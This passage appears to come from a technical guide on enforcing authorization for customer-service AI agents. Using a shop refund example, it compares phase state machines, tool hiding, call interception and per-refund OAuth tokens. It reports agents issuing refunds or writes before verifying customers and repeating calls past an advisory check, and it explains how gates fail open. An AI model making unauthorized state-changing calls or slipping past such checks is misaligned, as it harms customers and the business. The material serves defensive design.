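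Even the per-task rate of 11.7 percent overstates how well the machine worked. Of all the state-changing calls Haiku made under the machine, 27.6 percent came before verification, compared with 12.5 percent under skill files. A per-task rate can fall because the agent verifies more customers or because it reaches a state-changing call in fewer conversations. An agent that completes 5 percent of its tasks may well be reaching those calls less often.

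The rate also includes some harmless calls. Lim and colleagues list `request_human_agent_transfer` as a state-changing tool, so when an agent transfers an unidentified customer to an employee, the call counts as an unauthorized write.

### Why the phase check let writes through

If the conversation was in the execution phase and the `verified` flag was false, the state machine sent it back to verification. This rule only chose the next phase and never checked the state-changing call itself. The code also had to infer the phase, and sometimes it was wrong. Lim and colleagues explain that an agent could make a state-changing call while the code placed the conversation in the advisory or confirmation phase, where the rule didn't apply.

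The same could happen in the shop. A customer opens with a general question about refunds, and the code assigns an advisory phase. The customer then asks for 80 euros back, and the model calls `issue_refund`. If the runtime accepts the call, the customer gets the money without authentication, because the only check is attached to a different phase. Removing `issue_refund` from the advisory phase and rejecting calls to tools outside the current list would prevent this. These measures wouldn't help if the code wrongly moved the conversation to Pay, where `issue_refund` is available.

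### The same rule on the write tools

In a follow-up, Lim and colleagues removed the phases and attached the rule to the tools. The agent was the unaided one again, with all its tools and no extra instructions. If it made a state-changing call before a successful `log_verification`, the software intercepted the call and asked the agent to verify the customer first. They ran this on DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the documents given:

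| Agent | Tasks scored | Unauthorized-write rate | Success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 93 | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
| Seven-phase machine | 90 | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| Rule on the write tools | 96 | 0.0% | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

None of the 467 state-changing calls ran before verification, as expected from a correct gate. The agent also completed about as many tasks as it did unaided, which is the more useful result. The small gain is within the noise, since repeated runs of this model differed by about three tasks. Runs cost about two and a half times as much, which Lim and colleagues attribute to longer conversations.

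The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one run with one model, and the unaided agent broke the rule in only 4 of its 93 tasks (4.3 percent), so the gate had little to block. Haiku, which broke the rule at a baseline rate of 41.7 percent, would have been a harder test of whether an agent recovers after a rejection, but Lim and colleagues didn't run that test. The experiment is good evidence for attaching the rule to the tools, mostly because the phase machine did so badly. It is weaker evidence that the gate leaves success unchanged for an agent that often forgets to verify.

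### The effect of the simulated customer

Whether an agent makes an unauthorized write depends partly on the customer. The agent can verify the customer's identity early if they volunteer a date of birth and an address, but if they answer vaguely, the conversation may reach a state-changing call before verification is complete.

Lim and colleagues measured this with Qwen3.5-Flash and the documents given. The unaided agent's unauthorized-write rate was 32.0 percent when GPT-4o-mini played the customer and 10.4 percent when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. With skill files, the rate was about 11 percent for both customers, so the files' apparent benefit disappeared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. For Haiku, the benefit remained after a similar change of customer.

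A compliance rate therefore depends on both the agent and the kind of customer it was tested with. Rates from studies with different simulated customers aren't comparable, and they may not predict how often the agent will break the rules with a shop's real customers.

### Where phases help

Other experiments have found large gains from phases, mostly in procedures with many steps in a fixed order. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) represented procedures for telecom support, online shopping and loan applications as graphs of steps. One agent had the whole procedure in its prompt. The other received one step at a time, and code chose the next step based on the result of each tool call. For example, the code opened the approval step if a loan applicant's risk level was "acceptable". A conversation scored zero if any tool call was missing, extra or out of order. Otherwise, its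 score was the share of arguments that were correct.

Over 703 conversations, GPT-4o's average score rose from 0.564 with the full prompt to 0.717 with the state machine. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.649 with the machine and so beat the larger model with the full prompt. The gain came from conversations in which something went wrong:

| GPT-4o | Full prompt | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 |
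| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 |
| The customer can't supply a detail | 0.309 | 0.530 |

Agents given the full prompt often continued after a failed check. The state machine prevented this by keeping the next step unavailable when a check failed.

Several differences may explain why this machine succeeded where the bank's failed. Its code read the next step from a tool result and didn't have to infer what the customer was doing. The procedure was also complete and known in advance, while the bank's agent had to assemble its rules from many documents. The test favoured the machine, because the answer key came from the same graph and each simulated customer followed one path through it. The models are now old. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which uses this design in its clients' call centres.

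Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuide*, provide more direct evidence that the order of the steps matters. They counted how much of each policy in τ²-Bench consists of steps in a required order. Their system then turned each policy into a graph, and a second model tracked the agent's position in it and told the agent what to do next. GPT-5.4 played both roles. The table gives pass^4 (success in all four attempts):

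| Domain | Share of policy that is ordered steps | Unaided | With the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 54.0% | 0.193 | 0.614 |
| Airline | 4.7% | 0.460 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 3.6% | 0.596 | 0.614 |

The gain was by far the largest in telecom, where the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to change on the phone and check that it worked. Many of these steps involve no state-changing call by the agent, so a gate on those calls never runs at those steps. An earlier system that checked only state-changing calls scored 0.202 in telecom, barely more than the unaided agent. Kang and colleagues also prove that even a perfect checker can keep an agent on a procedure throughout only if it runs before every possible first wrong step. Checking only state-changing calls is therefore enough only if every possible first wrong step is a state-changing call.

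Putting the graph in the agent's own prompt, for it to follow by itself, didn't help. On 40 telecom tasks, pass^4 for permitted changes was 0.053 with or without the graph in the prompt, and 0.684 when the second model tracked the position in the graph.

But a shop shouldn't use this system as its only protection. It removes the first unauthorized state-changing call after each customer message, then switches that check off until the customer writes again. If the agent immediately repeats the call, the call goes through. Kang and colleagues describe the check as advisory and suggest stricter handling where companies need it. The tracking also costs about 40 cents per conversation. For refunds, the shop could use phases to guide the agent and a gate on `issue_refund` to protect the money.

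Phases are also useful when part of the work needs a specialist, such as an agent that handles only damaged goods. LangChain's *Handoffs* describes making each specialist a separate node in a LangGraph workflow and transferring control with a tool call. The developer chooses which messages the new agent receives, and LangChain advises against passing on the whole conversation. The shop should therefore keep the authentication record in the workflow state, where the gate can read it after the transfer. Otherwise the specialist may have to authenticate the customer again, or may proceed as if another agent already had.

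### Where phases get in the way

Customers sometimes make a second request before the first is finished. Suppose customer 208 is in the Pay phase for order 4417 and asks whether order 4530 can be returned too. If the conversation stays in Pay, the agent can't look up the second order. If it goes back to Review, the state machine can no longer record that the first refund was ready.

Salesforce sends every customer message first to a router, which selects a subagent. According to Salesforce's *Agent Script Flow of Control*, a transition discards the previous subagent's instructions and never returns control to that subagent. The agent can therefore switch to any topic the customer raises, but it keeps only the progress that the developer stored in variables.

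LangChain's sample gives the agent tools for going back to an earlier step, but these leave the old warranty status in place until the agent records a new one. In a refund, going back to choose a different order should also clear any approval for the first order. LangChain suggests reconsidering the structure if customers need to move freely between most steps.

Kang and colleagues handle several open requests better by recording a separate position for each. A single machine would need a state for every combination of positions, which comes to 5², or 25, states for two requests with five phases each. Authentication can still be shared between requests because it concerns the customer, not the order.

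The same growth occurs within a single request. Suppose a refund needs *k* checks that can succeed in any order. A machine whose state records exactly which checks have succeeded needs 2^*k* states, one for each combination. Three checks need 8 states and ten need 1,024. The number is smaller if some checks depend on others. For example, if the agent can look up an order only after authentication but can retrieve the policy at any time, these three checks need 6 states.

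A developer can avoid this by fixing the order of the checks, which takes only *k* + 1 states. But then the agent can't retrieve the policy early, even if the customer's first question is about it. SHERPA allows states within states, which makes a large machine easier to draw, but the combinations remain. It is simpler to store *k* separate facts and have the gate require all of them. The refund machine above does this in its Review phase, where the agent can retrieve the policy before or after looking up the order.

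### Deadlock and exits to a person

A conversation is deadlocked when no available step can move it forward. In the refund machine, a third failed code leads to Person. Without that exit, the conversation would be stuck in Identify if the shop sent the one-time code to an e-mail address that customer 208 no longer uses. Circular conditions can also cause deadlock, for example if an employee can approve only refunds that the agent has already requested, while the agent can request only approved refunds.

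The published samples have dead ends like these. In Salesforce's identity check, the router sends every unverified customer to the Identity subagent before it offers a transfer to an employee. Another Salesforce sample, on restricting subagents, allows transfers only for verified customers during business hours. Unless the Identity subagent has its own exit, a customer who can't verify also can't reach a person. In LangChain's sample, the first step has only one tool, which accepts "in warranty" or "out of warranty". The tool for reaching an employee appears two steps later, so if a customer doesn't know their warranty status, the model has to guess or keep asking.

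Agents don't reliably notice that they are stuck. In one of Lim and colleagues' tests with small models, all 27 of Gemma 4's tool calls in a task were the same search for the same customer name. Restrictions can make repetition more common. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro was given the documents, it repeated a failing call at least four times in a row in 1.1 percent of tasks unaided and in 6.7 percent with the phase machine. The machine's retry limits, such as three for `log_verification`, were meant to end these loops by moving the conversation to the escalation phase.

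A rejection that names the missing step can prevent some of these loops. *MENTOR* (2026) checks tool calls against rules about their order and arguments. When it blocks a forbidden call, it names an earlier call that the agent needs to make first. If the agent tried to issue a refund without authentication, the reply would name `authenticate_customer`. This doesn't help the customer with the old e-mail address, who needs someone who can check their identity another way.

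The exit to a person should therefore be available in every phase and shouldn't depend on the check that failed. *MarkovSim* (2026), an agent for engineering simulations, can similarly pause from any state when the agent itself fails. The rule on the bank's write tools may block a transfer to an employee until the customer passes verification, if it uses the same list of state-changing tools as the unauthorized-write rate. A transfer changes a record but moves no money, so it needs a weaker precondition than a refund. The employee can then identify the customer before approving anything.

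An exit that is too easy to take can also cause failures. In Kang and colleagues' audit of 18 failed runs, the second model sent the customer to a person too early in 10. In the other 8, the agent failed to make a needed transfer. Before launch, a developer can search the transition table for phases with no path to Close or Person, and for paths to either that require the customer to pass a check. Test conversations with customers who can't pass those checks would show whether the agent takes the exit when it should.

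## Hiding a tool versus refusing the call

The runtime can keep `issue_refund` unavailable by hiding the tool or refusing the call. Hiding leaves the tool out of the list the model receives until the preconditions hold. Refusing lets the model make the call, then intercepts it before it runs. LangChain's *Dynamic tool calling in LangGraph agents* recommends hiding as a way to enforce workflows, with authentication before sensitive actions as its example. Hiding alone is too weak for refunds, because the runtime builds the tool list before the model specifies which order to refund.

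### Four places to stop a refund

A refund on order 4417 passes four points where software can stop it:

1. The runtime builds the list of tools and sends it to the model.
2. The model generates a call.
3. The runtime receives the call and decides whether to run it.
4. The payment service receives the request and moves the money.

| Point | What the model receives | What the gate can check | If the model names `issue_refund` anyway |
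|---|---|---|---|
| Tool list | no description of the tool | workflow state and records, but no arguments | the outcome depends on the later points |
| Generation | usually the description, with a limit on which tools it can call | the same facts, and in some systems the call so far | the provider may rule out the name |
| Interception | the description, then a reason for the refusal | the same facts and the complete arguments | the runtime refuses the call |
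| Payment service | the description, then an error | the arguments, the caller's credentials and the service's own records | the service applies its usual checks |

When the runtime builds the tool list, it can check that customer 208 has authenticated and has an order that qualifies. If so, it shows the model `issue_refund`, and the model can request a refund for order 4417 or for another customer's order, 4471. The runtime can check the binding condition this early only if it sets the order number itself, for example by offering a refund tool that takes no arguments and always applies to order 4417.

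A developer can restrict the model's choice during generation without changing the tool list. According to *Advanced Tool Features* in the Pydantic AI documentation, OpenAI's and Google's APIs accept the full list together with the names of the tools the model may call at this step. (Agent-C's solver also works during generation when the model is open.) A strict argument format does not replace this restriction. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains that the grammar behind its strict mode covers the full set of tools, including those the developer is currently withholding from the model.

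Interception is the first point where the complete arguments exist, so a gate there can test the whole refund precondition. The payment service has the arguments too, and it's the only one of the four points that receives refund requests from other software. But it has no access to the conversation, so it can't check whether customer 208 has authenticated unless the runtime passes it that information.

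A model can name a tool that isn't on its list because the name often appears elsewhere in the prompt. The shop's instructions or another tool's description may mention it. If the agent has already made one refund in this chat, the conversation contains a complete example of the call, and hiding the tool doesn't remove that example. Nous Research's *Tools Runtime*, the documentation for an agent called Hermes, describes a partial remedy. After filtering the list, the runtime rewrites some of the remaining descriptions so that they refer only to tools the model still has.

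### Both checks in code

LangChain's framework has a hook for each method. In LangChain's *Custom middleware*, `wrap_model_call` surrounds each request to the model and `wrap_tool_call` surrounds each tool call. Middleware is code that a developer inserts at such points. This function hides the refund tool:

```python
@wrap_model_call
def hide_refund(request, handler):
    tools = request.tools
    if not customer_authenticated(request.state):
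        tools = [t for t in tools if t.name != "issue_refund"]
    return handler(request.override(tools=tools))
```

And this one refuses the call:

```python
@wrap_tool_call
def refuse_refund(request, handler):
    call = request.tool_call
    if call["name"] == "issue_refund":
        problem = refund_problem(call["args"], request.state)
        if problem:
            return ToolMessage(content=problem,
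                               tool_call_id=call["id"],
                               status="error")
    return handler(request)
```

The shop has to write `customer_authenticated` and `refund_problem` itself. The second compares the arguments with the order database and returns a reason if any condition fails.

In the second function, the tool runs only when the code reaches `handler(request)`. If `refund_problem` crashes because the database is down, the code never reaches that call and no money moves, so the gate fails closed. LangChain advises against letting middleware errors crash the agent, but if a developer follows that advice by catching the error and then calling `handler(request)`, the gate fails open.

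With the first function alone, a refund call can still run if the model makes it from memory. LangChain requires developers to register all tools when they create the agent, and the filter changes only what the model receives. The executor, the part of the runtime that runs calls, still has `issue_refund`. By default, the executor can't run a tool that the developer never registered, even if middleware shows it to the model, according to *Are dynamic tool lists allowed when using create_agent?*, a thread on LangChain's forum.

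### What the frameworks provide

| Framework | Hiding | Stopping a call already made |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | `is_enabled` | `needs_approval` pauses the call, or the tool's code returns an error |
| LangChain | a filter in `wrap_model_call` | a check in `wrap_tool_call` |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | `add_tools` and `remove_tools` | function middleware |
| Salesforce Agent Script | `available when` | a check in the action's own code |
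| Rasa Maestro | `requires` | the same `requires` condition, plus an optional confirmation |

*Tools*, OpenAI's guide to its Agents SDK, describes `is_enabled` as either a fixed value or a function that returns true or false. The function receives the context of the run and the agent, but no call arguments, because the model hasn't made a call yet. A disabled tool is "completely hidden from the LLM". By default, the SDK ends the run with an error if the model calls a tool that isn't registered on the agent. This prevents the refund or payment but also ends the customer's conversation, so developers should test what happens when the model calls a disabled tool.

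Salesforce's sample comes closest to the refund example. It makes `create_return` available only when `order_return_eligible` is true and `order_id` has a value. Salesforce says it hides tools because customers might talk the model into using a feature, and because the model might make reasoning errors in long conversations. The sample also instructs the agent to explain why an order isn't eligible, which matters because the agent still has to answer the customer when it has no return tool. But the sample doesn't link the two variables, so if the customer switches to another order and the code updates only `order_id`, the first order's eligibility unlocks a return on the second.

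In Rasa, one `requires` line both hides the tool and guards its execution. The runtime checks the condition whether the model or a scripted step calls the tool, and it keeps the tool hidden if it can't evaluate the condition. This is safe, but it makes mistakes hard to notice. If a developer writes a field name without its full prefix, for example, the tool may never appear. A panel in Rasa shows the current result of each gate, so the developer can find such errors before launch. The condition reads only stored fields, so the tool's code must check the amount and order number in each refund call.

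### Microsoft's caveats applied to a refund

Microsoft's *Controlling tool availability* discusses the limits of hiding tools and advises that a simple rule about order, such as reading a record before changing it, doesn't need a workflow. That fits the result from the simulated bank, where a rule on the write tools worked better than a seven-phase machine. In Microsoft's main sample, the model starts with only `get_record`, which calls `add_tools` when it runs to reveal `update_record`. The shop could likewise have `authenticate_customer` reveal `issue_refund` after a successful check.

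**The new tool list takes effect only at the next iteration, and calls already in the batch still run.** This delay is mostly harmless when the runtime adds a tool, since a model that requests authentication and a refund together would have to name a tool it hasn't been shown. But when the runtime removes a tool, the delay can let a repeated call through. Suppose the shop removes `issue_refund` after each successful refund, and the model requests the refund on order 4417 twice in one reply. The first call pays 80 euros and removes the tool, but the second still runs and pays another 80. A check at interception runs separately for each call, so it can stop the second one if the first has marked the order as refunded.

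**The list resets at the start of every run.** Microsoft presents this as an advantage because the gate is restored automatically, but a run typically covers one customer message. After customer 208 authenticates, the agent asks which order it's about, and the answer "4417" starts a new run in which `issue_refund` is hidden again. Repeating a step that just reads a record takes almost no effort, but repeating authentication would make the customer enter another one-time code. The shop should instead record the authentication in its workflow state and build the starting list from that.

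**The method is unavailable when the model calls functions by writing code.** Some agents give the model only one tool, which runs code, and the model writes a short program that calls several functions. Microsoft's CodeAct providers work this way. Calling `add_tools` from inside the program raises an error, and the developer can change the available functions only between runs. If the program contains both the authentication and the refund, the tool list can't change between them. A check inside `issue_refund` still works, because the program has to call that function to move any money.

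The feature is also experimental and exists only in the Python version of the framework.

### One variable for all customers

Microsoft's two samples store the number of the last fetched record in a global variable, `_last_fetched_id`. This is fine for a demonstration with one user, but in a service where many customers chat at once, they all share the same value.

The hiding sample doesn't even use the value. Its description states that fetching a record unlocks `update_record` for the same record, but the code of `update_record` accepts any record number once it is visible. The refusing sample does compare the two numbers. Here is what would happen if the shop copied that comparison for refunds:

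| Time | Chat with customer 208 | Chat with the owner of order 4471 | Stored number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:05:01 | agent looks up 4417 | | 4417 |
| 14:05:03 | | agent looks up 4471 | 4471 |
| 14:05:05 | refund on 4417: refused | | 4471 |
| 14:05:06 | refund on 4471: allowed | | 4471 |

Customer 208 is entitled to the first refund but doesn't get it. The refund on 4471 goes through although nobody in this chat has looked up that order. The refusal message makes things worse because it includes the number of the last fetched record, so at 14:05:05 it gives the model another customer's order number, one digit swap away from the right one.

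Storing the value separately for each conversation fixes the mix-up between chats, but the rule still requires only that the agent has fetched the record it is trying to change. If the model requests a refund on 4471 by mistake and gets the message to fetch 4471 first, it can do so and try again, and the gate will allow the call. The shop also needs the binding condition, which compares the owner of the order with the customer who authenticated.

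The comparison can also fail open. If the code can't read the arguments, it sets the requested number to `None`, Python's value for "nothing". Before the first lookup, the stored number is also `None`, so the two match and the call runs. Nobody would notice this in a demonstration, but a gate should check that a valid fact exists before it compares anything.

When a service runs on several servers, each server process has its own copy of the variable. If one server handles the lookup and another handles the refund, the second has no record of the lookup.

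### Forcing the first call

Hiding a tool and refusing a call both prevent calls. With forced tool choice, the developer instead requires the model to call a particular tool next by setting a parameter, usually named `tool_choice`. In Microsoft's example, the user asks for a change to a record, and the framework forces a call to `get_record` first, then lifts the requirement from the second iteration on.

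Forcing a tool call works well when its arguments are already known. The shop could force `search_policy` at the start of a refund conversation so that the agent never forgets the search. Forcing `authenticate_customer` works badly, because if customer 208 opens with "I want my money back", the model has to fill in an e-mail address and a one-time code that it doesn't have. It would probably invent them, and each invented code counts as a failed attempt.

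A forced call can also fail. A Pydantic sample forces a tool at every step until the tool returns a result, which is stricter than forcing it once. But the sample counts any ordinary result as success, so if `authenticate_customer` returns the text "wrong code", the sample stops forcing the call. To keep the requirement in place, the function has to signal the failure as an error that asks the model to try again.

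Not all providers fully support forcing a tool call, either. Pydantic's overview lists full support for OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic doesn't allow it while the model is using extended reasoning. With some xAI models, the setting falls back to "auto", which lets the model decide whether to call a tool. Anthropic also notes that even without extended reasoning, the model doesn't write out any reasoning before a forced call.

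After the forced call, the model can request any refund it likes, so a gate on `issue_refund` is still necessary.

### The cost of changing the list

With prompt caching, providers charge less for the beginning of a prompt if they have recently processed exactly the same text. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a prompt starts with the tool definitions, followed by the instructions and then the conversation. A change to one part invalidates the cache for that part and everything after it. Revealing `issue_refund` mid-chat changes the tool definitions, so the provider has to process the whole prompt again. Changing `tool_choice` invalidates only the cached conversation.

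Suppose the prompt has reached 10,000 tokens when the customer authenticates. At Anthropic's prices in November 2026, in US cents, the difference is:

| Model | Reading 10,000 stored tokens | Processing and storing them again |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.2 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.01 | 0.125 |

Ten cents is trivial on an 80-euro refund unless the shop pays it at every customer message. A busy shop would usually pay less, because conversations in the same workspace can share stored text. If another customer's chat has recently used the longer tool list, the provider has already stored the tools and instructions and must reprocess only this customer's messages. For this to work, the developer has to mark the end of the instructions so that the provider stores the text up to that point.

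The cost has nevertheless led developers to avoid hiding tools. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), an April article about the company's coding agent, warns against ever adding or removing tools during a session. The agent has a planning mode in which it shouldn't edit files. Instead of hiding the editing tools in this mode, the team kept every tool on the list and added a message telling the model not to edit. For a refund, that would put the rule back into the instructions. Refusing the call avoids both problems, because `issue_refund` stays on the list, so the prompt doesn't change, and the runtime still blocks the call.

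Anthropic has since removed much of the drawback of hiding tools. On models that support it, a beta feature lets the runtime add a tool through a message in the conversation, which leaves the stored text intact. A developer can also declare a tool at the start, withhold it until such a message makes it available, and withdraw it later. The shop could declare `issue_refund` this way and make it available when authentication succeeds. The agent shouldn't also have Anthropic's tool search, which lets the model find withheld tools on its own. Withholding `issue_refund` would then still save tokens, but the model could find it before the customer has authenticated.

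Pydantic reports that OpenAI (in its newer Responses interface) and Google let developers limit which tools a model can call without ever breaking the cache, because the full tool list stays in the prompt.

### After a refusal

When the runtime refuses a call, the model receives a message in place of the result. It may then do the missing step, ask the customer for something, or send the same call again. In one task of the airline study, the agent kept repeating a forbidden call. The bank agent, by contrast, rarely needed blocking and completed about as many tasks with the gate as without it.

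Sadani and Kumar give precise figures for how models recover from rejected calls, but little evidence supports them. Their system, Tool Attention, keeps short summaries of all tools in the prompt and full descriptions of only a few. It rejects any call to a tool outside the current selection. They report rejections on 2.3 percent of turns. After 78 percent of these, the model chose an available tool on the next turn, and after the other 22 percent it asked the user for clarification.

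Sadani and Kumar say, however, that their evaluation was a simulation with no live agents. They wrote prompts for 500 invented tasks and counted the tokens, then projected the success rates from other people's published data. They don't explain how a simulation without live agents produced calls to reject, or recoveries from a rejection. They also write that the check never caused an unrecoverable failure, but their analysis of 29 failed tasks includes 3 in which the model didn't recover after a rejection. Those 29 failures are exactly what their projected success rate of 94.2 percent implies for 500 tasks. The 78 percent therefore can't be used to estimate how often a real agent would recover.

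What the shop can control is the message. Microsoft's sample returns a correction that names the missing step, which is useful when the agent can take that step. Other refusals need a different reply:

| Reason for refusing | What the message should tell the model |
|---|---|
| no authentication | ask for the e-mail address and one-time code, then call `authenticate_customer` |
| another customer's order | check the order number with the customer; don't look for the owner |
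| delivery 34 days ago | no retry will succeed; offer a transfer to an employee |
| order database unavailable | try once more, then offer a transfer |

If the message for the late order said only "refund not allowed", the model might try a smaller amount or another payment method. Those calls would also fail, but the customer would have to wait through them.

If the agent keeps retrying despite a good refusal message, a limit on attempts ends the loop. Pydantic counts failed attempts separately for each tool and ends the run with an error when a tool exceeds its limit. An attempt counts as failed when the arguments are invalid, the tool times out or the tool's code explicitly requests a retry, so a refusal returned as an ordinary result doesn't count. LangChain's *Middleware* lists ready-made limits on tool calls and model calls. When a limit ends the run, the shop's code should transfer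 the customer to an employee, or the customer will see only an error.

### Complete mediation

Complete mediation, an old principle in computer security, requires a check on every access to a protected operation, by every route. A check on the tool list doesn't meet this requirement, because the list affects what the model is likely to request, while the protected operation is the payment.

| Route to the payment | Hiding | Interception in the runtime | Check in the payment service |
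|---|---|---|---|
| the model calls a visible tool for the wrong order | no protection | covered | covered |
| the model names a hidden tool | depends on the executor | covered | covered |
| a scripted step runs the tool | depends on the framework | covered if the step passes the same check | covered |
| the model writes a program that calls the function | no protection within a run | covered if the program's calls pass the same check | covered |
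| other software calls the payment service | no protection | no protection | covered |

"Covered" means only that a check runs. The check can catch the error only if it can read the relevant facts, and the payment service usually can't read the authentication result.

A check on the tool call can still miss some executions if other middleware runs inside it. LangChain's middleware functions nest, with the first on the list outermost. Its documentation recommends putting critical middleware first, but this can be a mistake for a refund gate. Suppose an automatic retry comes after the gate. The gate approves one call, the payment system times out after moving the money, and the retry sends the payment again without another check. A function further in could also change the arguments after the gate has approved them. If the gate is innermost, it checks every attempt with its final arguments,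 though it must also detect that an earlier attempt may have succeeded.

Hiding a tool is still worthwhile for other reasons. Microsoft and LangChain both expect models to choose more accurately from a shorter list. This is plausible, but neither page reports a measurement, and the bank's phase machine did worse with its restricted lists. A model that doesn't have `issue_refund` yet is also less likely to waste a call on it, and a customer is less likely to talk it into trying. But the model may wrongly tell an unauthenticated customer that the shop can't make refunds. Saying in the instructions that refunds become possible after authentication avoids this without naming the tool.

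For order 4417, the shop could therefore hide `issue_refund` until the customer authenticates and check the full precondition on every call. Other software could still bypass the runtime and pay out, as in the last route in the table. To prevent this, the payment service must accept refund requests only from authorized callers.

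## Permission scopes: what a credential allows, and when

A credential is data, such as a password or a signed token, that a system such as the payment service accepts as evidence of who is calling or what the caller may do. Its scope is the set of operations it allows. An ordinary scope doesn't change when a customer authenticates, so it can't replace a gate. But the shop can issue a separate credential for each refund, and only after the checks have succeeded.

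### A standing permission to issue refunds

OAuth is a common standard for giving one program limited access to another. An authorization server issues an access token to a program, which sends it with each request, and the receiving service checks the token before it acts. In *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell describe a scope as the token's "limited capability", such as reading a person's profile. They explain that scopes suit broad, fixed permissions like this one but can't express permission to transfer 45 euros to a particular merchant.

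Suppose the shop's runtime holds a token with the scope `refund:write`. When it sends a refund request, the payment service checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired, is meant for this service and includes `refund:write`. The token passes these checks in every chat, from the first message on. If a stranger types the number of order 4417 and the model calls `issue_refund` without authenticating them, the payment service receives a valid token and pays.

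| | Scope `refund:write` | Gate on `issue_refund` |
|---|---|---|
| Decides whether | this program may ever issue refunds | this refund may run now |
| Time of the decision | before the chat, when the program gets its token | at each call |
| Order 4417, nobody authenticated | allows | blocks |
| Order 4471, customer 208 authenticated | allows | blocks |

A gate in the runtime would block both calls, but it can't block calls that bypass the runtime. The shop might also have a nightly script that refunds cancelled pre-orders using the same credential as the agent. The script calls the payment service directly, so a bug in it could refund any order without triggering the agent's gate. An attacker who copied the credential from the script could do the same. Giving the script its own credential would let the shop revoke one without the other, but both credentials would still permit any refund.

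### A token for one refund

The shop can put the check where no program can avoid it by setting up a separate service, here called the refund authorizer, and having the payment service accept only tokens that this authorizer has signed. For order 4417, the steps are:

1. At 14:02, customer 208 enters the one-time code. The identity service checks it and records an authentication for this chat that expires at 14:32.
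2. The model calls `issue_refund`. Before running the call, the runtime asks the authorizer for permission to refund 80 euros on order 4417.
3. The authorizer reads the authentication from the identity service and the order from the company's database. It checks the owner, the delivery date, the amount and the payment method. If any check fails, it returns the reason and no token.
4. If all the checks succeed, the authorizer signs a token at 14:06 with its private key, a secret that no other program has.
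5. The runtime attaches the token to the refund request. The model never receives the token, so nobody can talk the model into revealing it.
6. The payment service verifies the signature with the authorizer's public key, which can check signatures but can't create them. It then compares the token with the request.
7. If everything matches, the payment service marks the token as used and pays.

The token contains these fields, whose short names are standard ones:

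| Field | Value | What the payment service checks |
|---|---|---|
| `iss`, the issuer | refund authorizer | the signature is this issuer's |
| `aud`, the audience | payment service | the token is meant for this service |
| `sub`, the subject | customer 208 | the refund request is for this customer |
| `auth_time` | 14:02 | the login is recent enough |
| `exp`, the expiry | 14:11 | this time hasn't passed |
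| `jti`, the token's number | a unique value | no earlier request has used it |
| `authorization_details` | refund, order 4417, at most 80 euros, original card | the request stays within these limits |

The credential now carries the workflow state. The payment service doesn't need access to the conversation, because the signature is evidence that the authorizer has checked that state. If the model's call names order 4471 instead, the authorizer finds that the order belongs to another customer and doesn't sign. Even someone who steals the token for order 4417 can only send 80 euros to customer 208's card.

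An ordinary access token works any number of times until it expires, so the payment service has to enforce single use by storing each used token's ID at least until the token expires. This doesn't prevent two refunds on the same order. If the runtime requests two tokens for order 4417 before either refund reaches the database, both tokens would be valid. The authorizer should therefore reserve the 80 euros when it signs the first token and release them only when it knows that the payment didn't happen.

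The token also records the facts as they were at 14:06. If customer 208 logs out at 14:08, the refund can still go through until 14:11. A shop that can't accept this can use token introspection, in which the payment service checks with the authorizer that the token is still active before paying. The authorizer can then cancel the token at logout, but no refund can run while the authorizer is down.

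This works only if the payment service stops accepting `refund:write`. The nightly script and the employees' refund screen also have to request tokens from the authorizer, which can apply different rules to each.

### What the standards cover

Standards already cover much of this design. RFC 9396, by Lodderstedt and colleagues, defines the field `authorization_details`, which holds one or more structured descriptions of what a program may do. In its main example, a program may pay 123.50 euros into a named merchant's bank account. The authorization server asks the user to consent to these details, and it must reject any description with an unknown type or field.

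The standard leaves the meaning of each type to the people who design the service. The shop would have to define a "refund" type and specify whether "80 euros" is an exact amount or a maximum. A description with several values in the standard's common fields permits every combination of them. For example, one that lists reading and writing as actions, and contacts and photos as data, permits both actions on both kinds of data. If the shop's type worked the same way, a token that listed two orders and two cards in one description would let the agent refund either order to either card. Putting each order and its card in a separate description avoids this.

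RFC 9396 doesn't specify how the payment service can tell a program which details are missing. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), which is still a draft, proposes an `insufficient_authorization_details` error for this.

A refund may also need a more recent login than the one behind the token. Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, or RFC 9470, standardize the request for a new one. Suppose the shop requires a login within the last five minutes for refunds above 200 euros, and customer 208, who authenticated at 14:02, wants the approved 250 euros for order 4530 at 14:20. The exchange would go like this:

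1. The payment service rejects the token with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and a `max_age` of 300 seconds.
2. The runtime sends the customer to the authorization server to log in again.
3. The authorization server issues a new token with the new login time.
4. The runtime repeats the request with this token.

The payment service can also use the `acr_values` field to require a stronger kind of login. Renewing a token doesn't change its `auth_time`, so a program can't make an old login look new. But the standard assumes that a person logged in to obtain the token. If the runtime uses its own token for all customers, that token contains no customer login to check.

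Many agents reach tools on other servers through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The July version of its rules, *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional, but a server that supports it must reject tokens issued for other services. If a token lacks a necessary scope, the server should reply with `insufficient_scope` and name the scopes the call needs, which may depend on its arguments. The agent's program then requests a new token that combines its old scopes with the new ones. A scope acquired for one refund therefore normally stays in the agent's later tokens, whereas the authorizer's token stops working after one payment.

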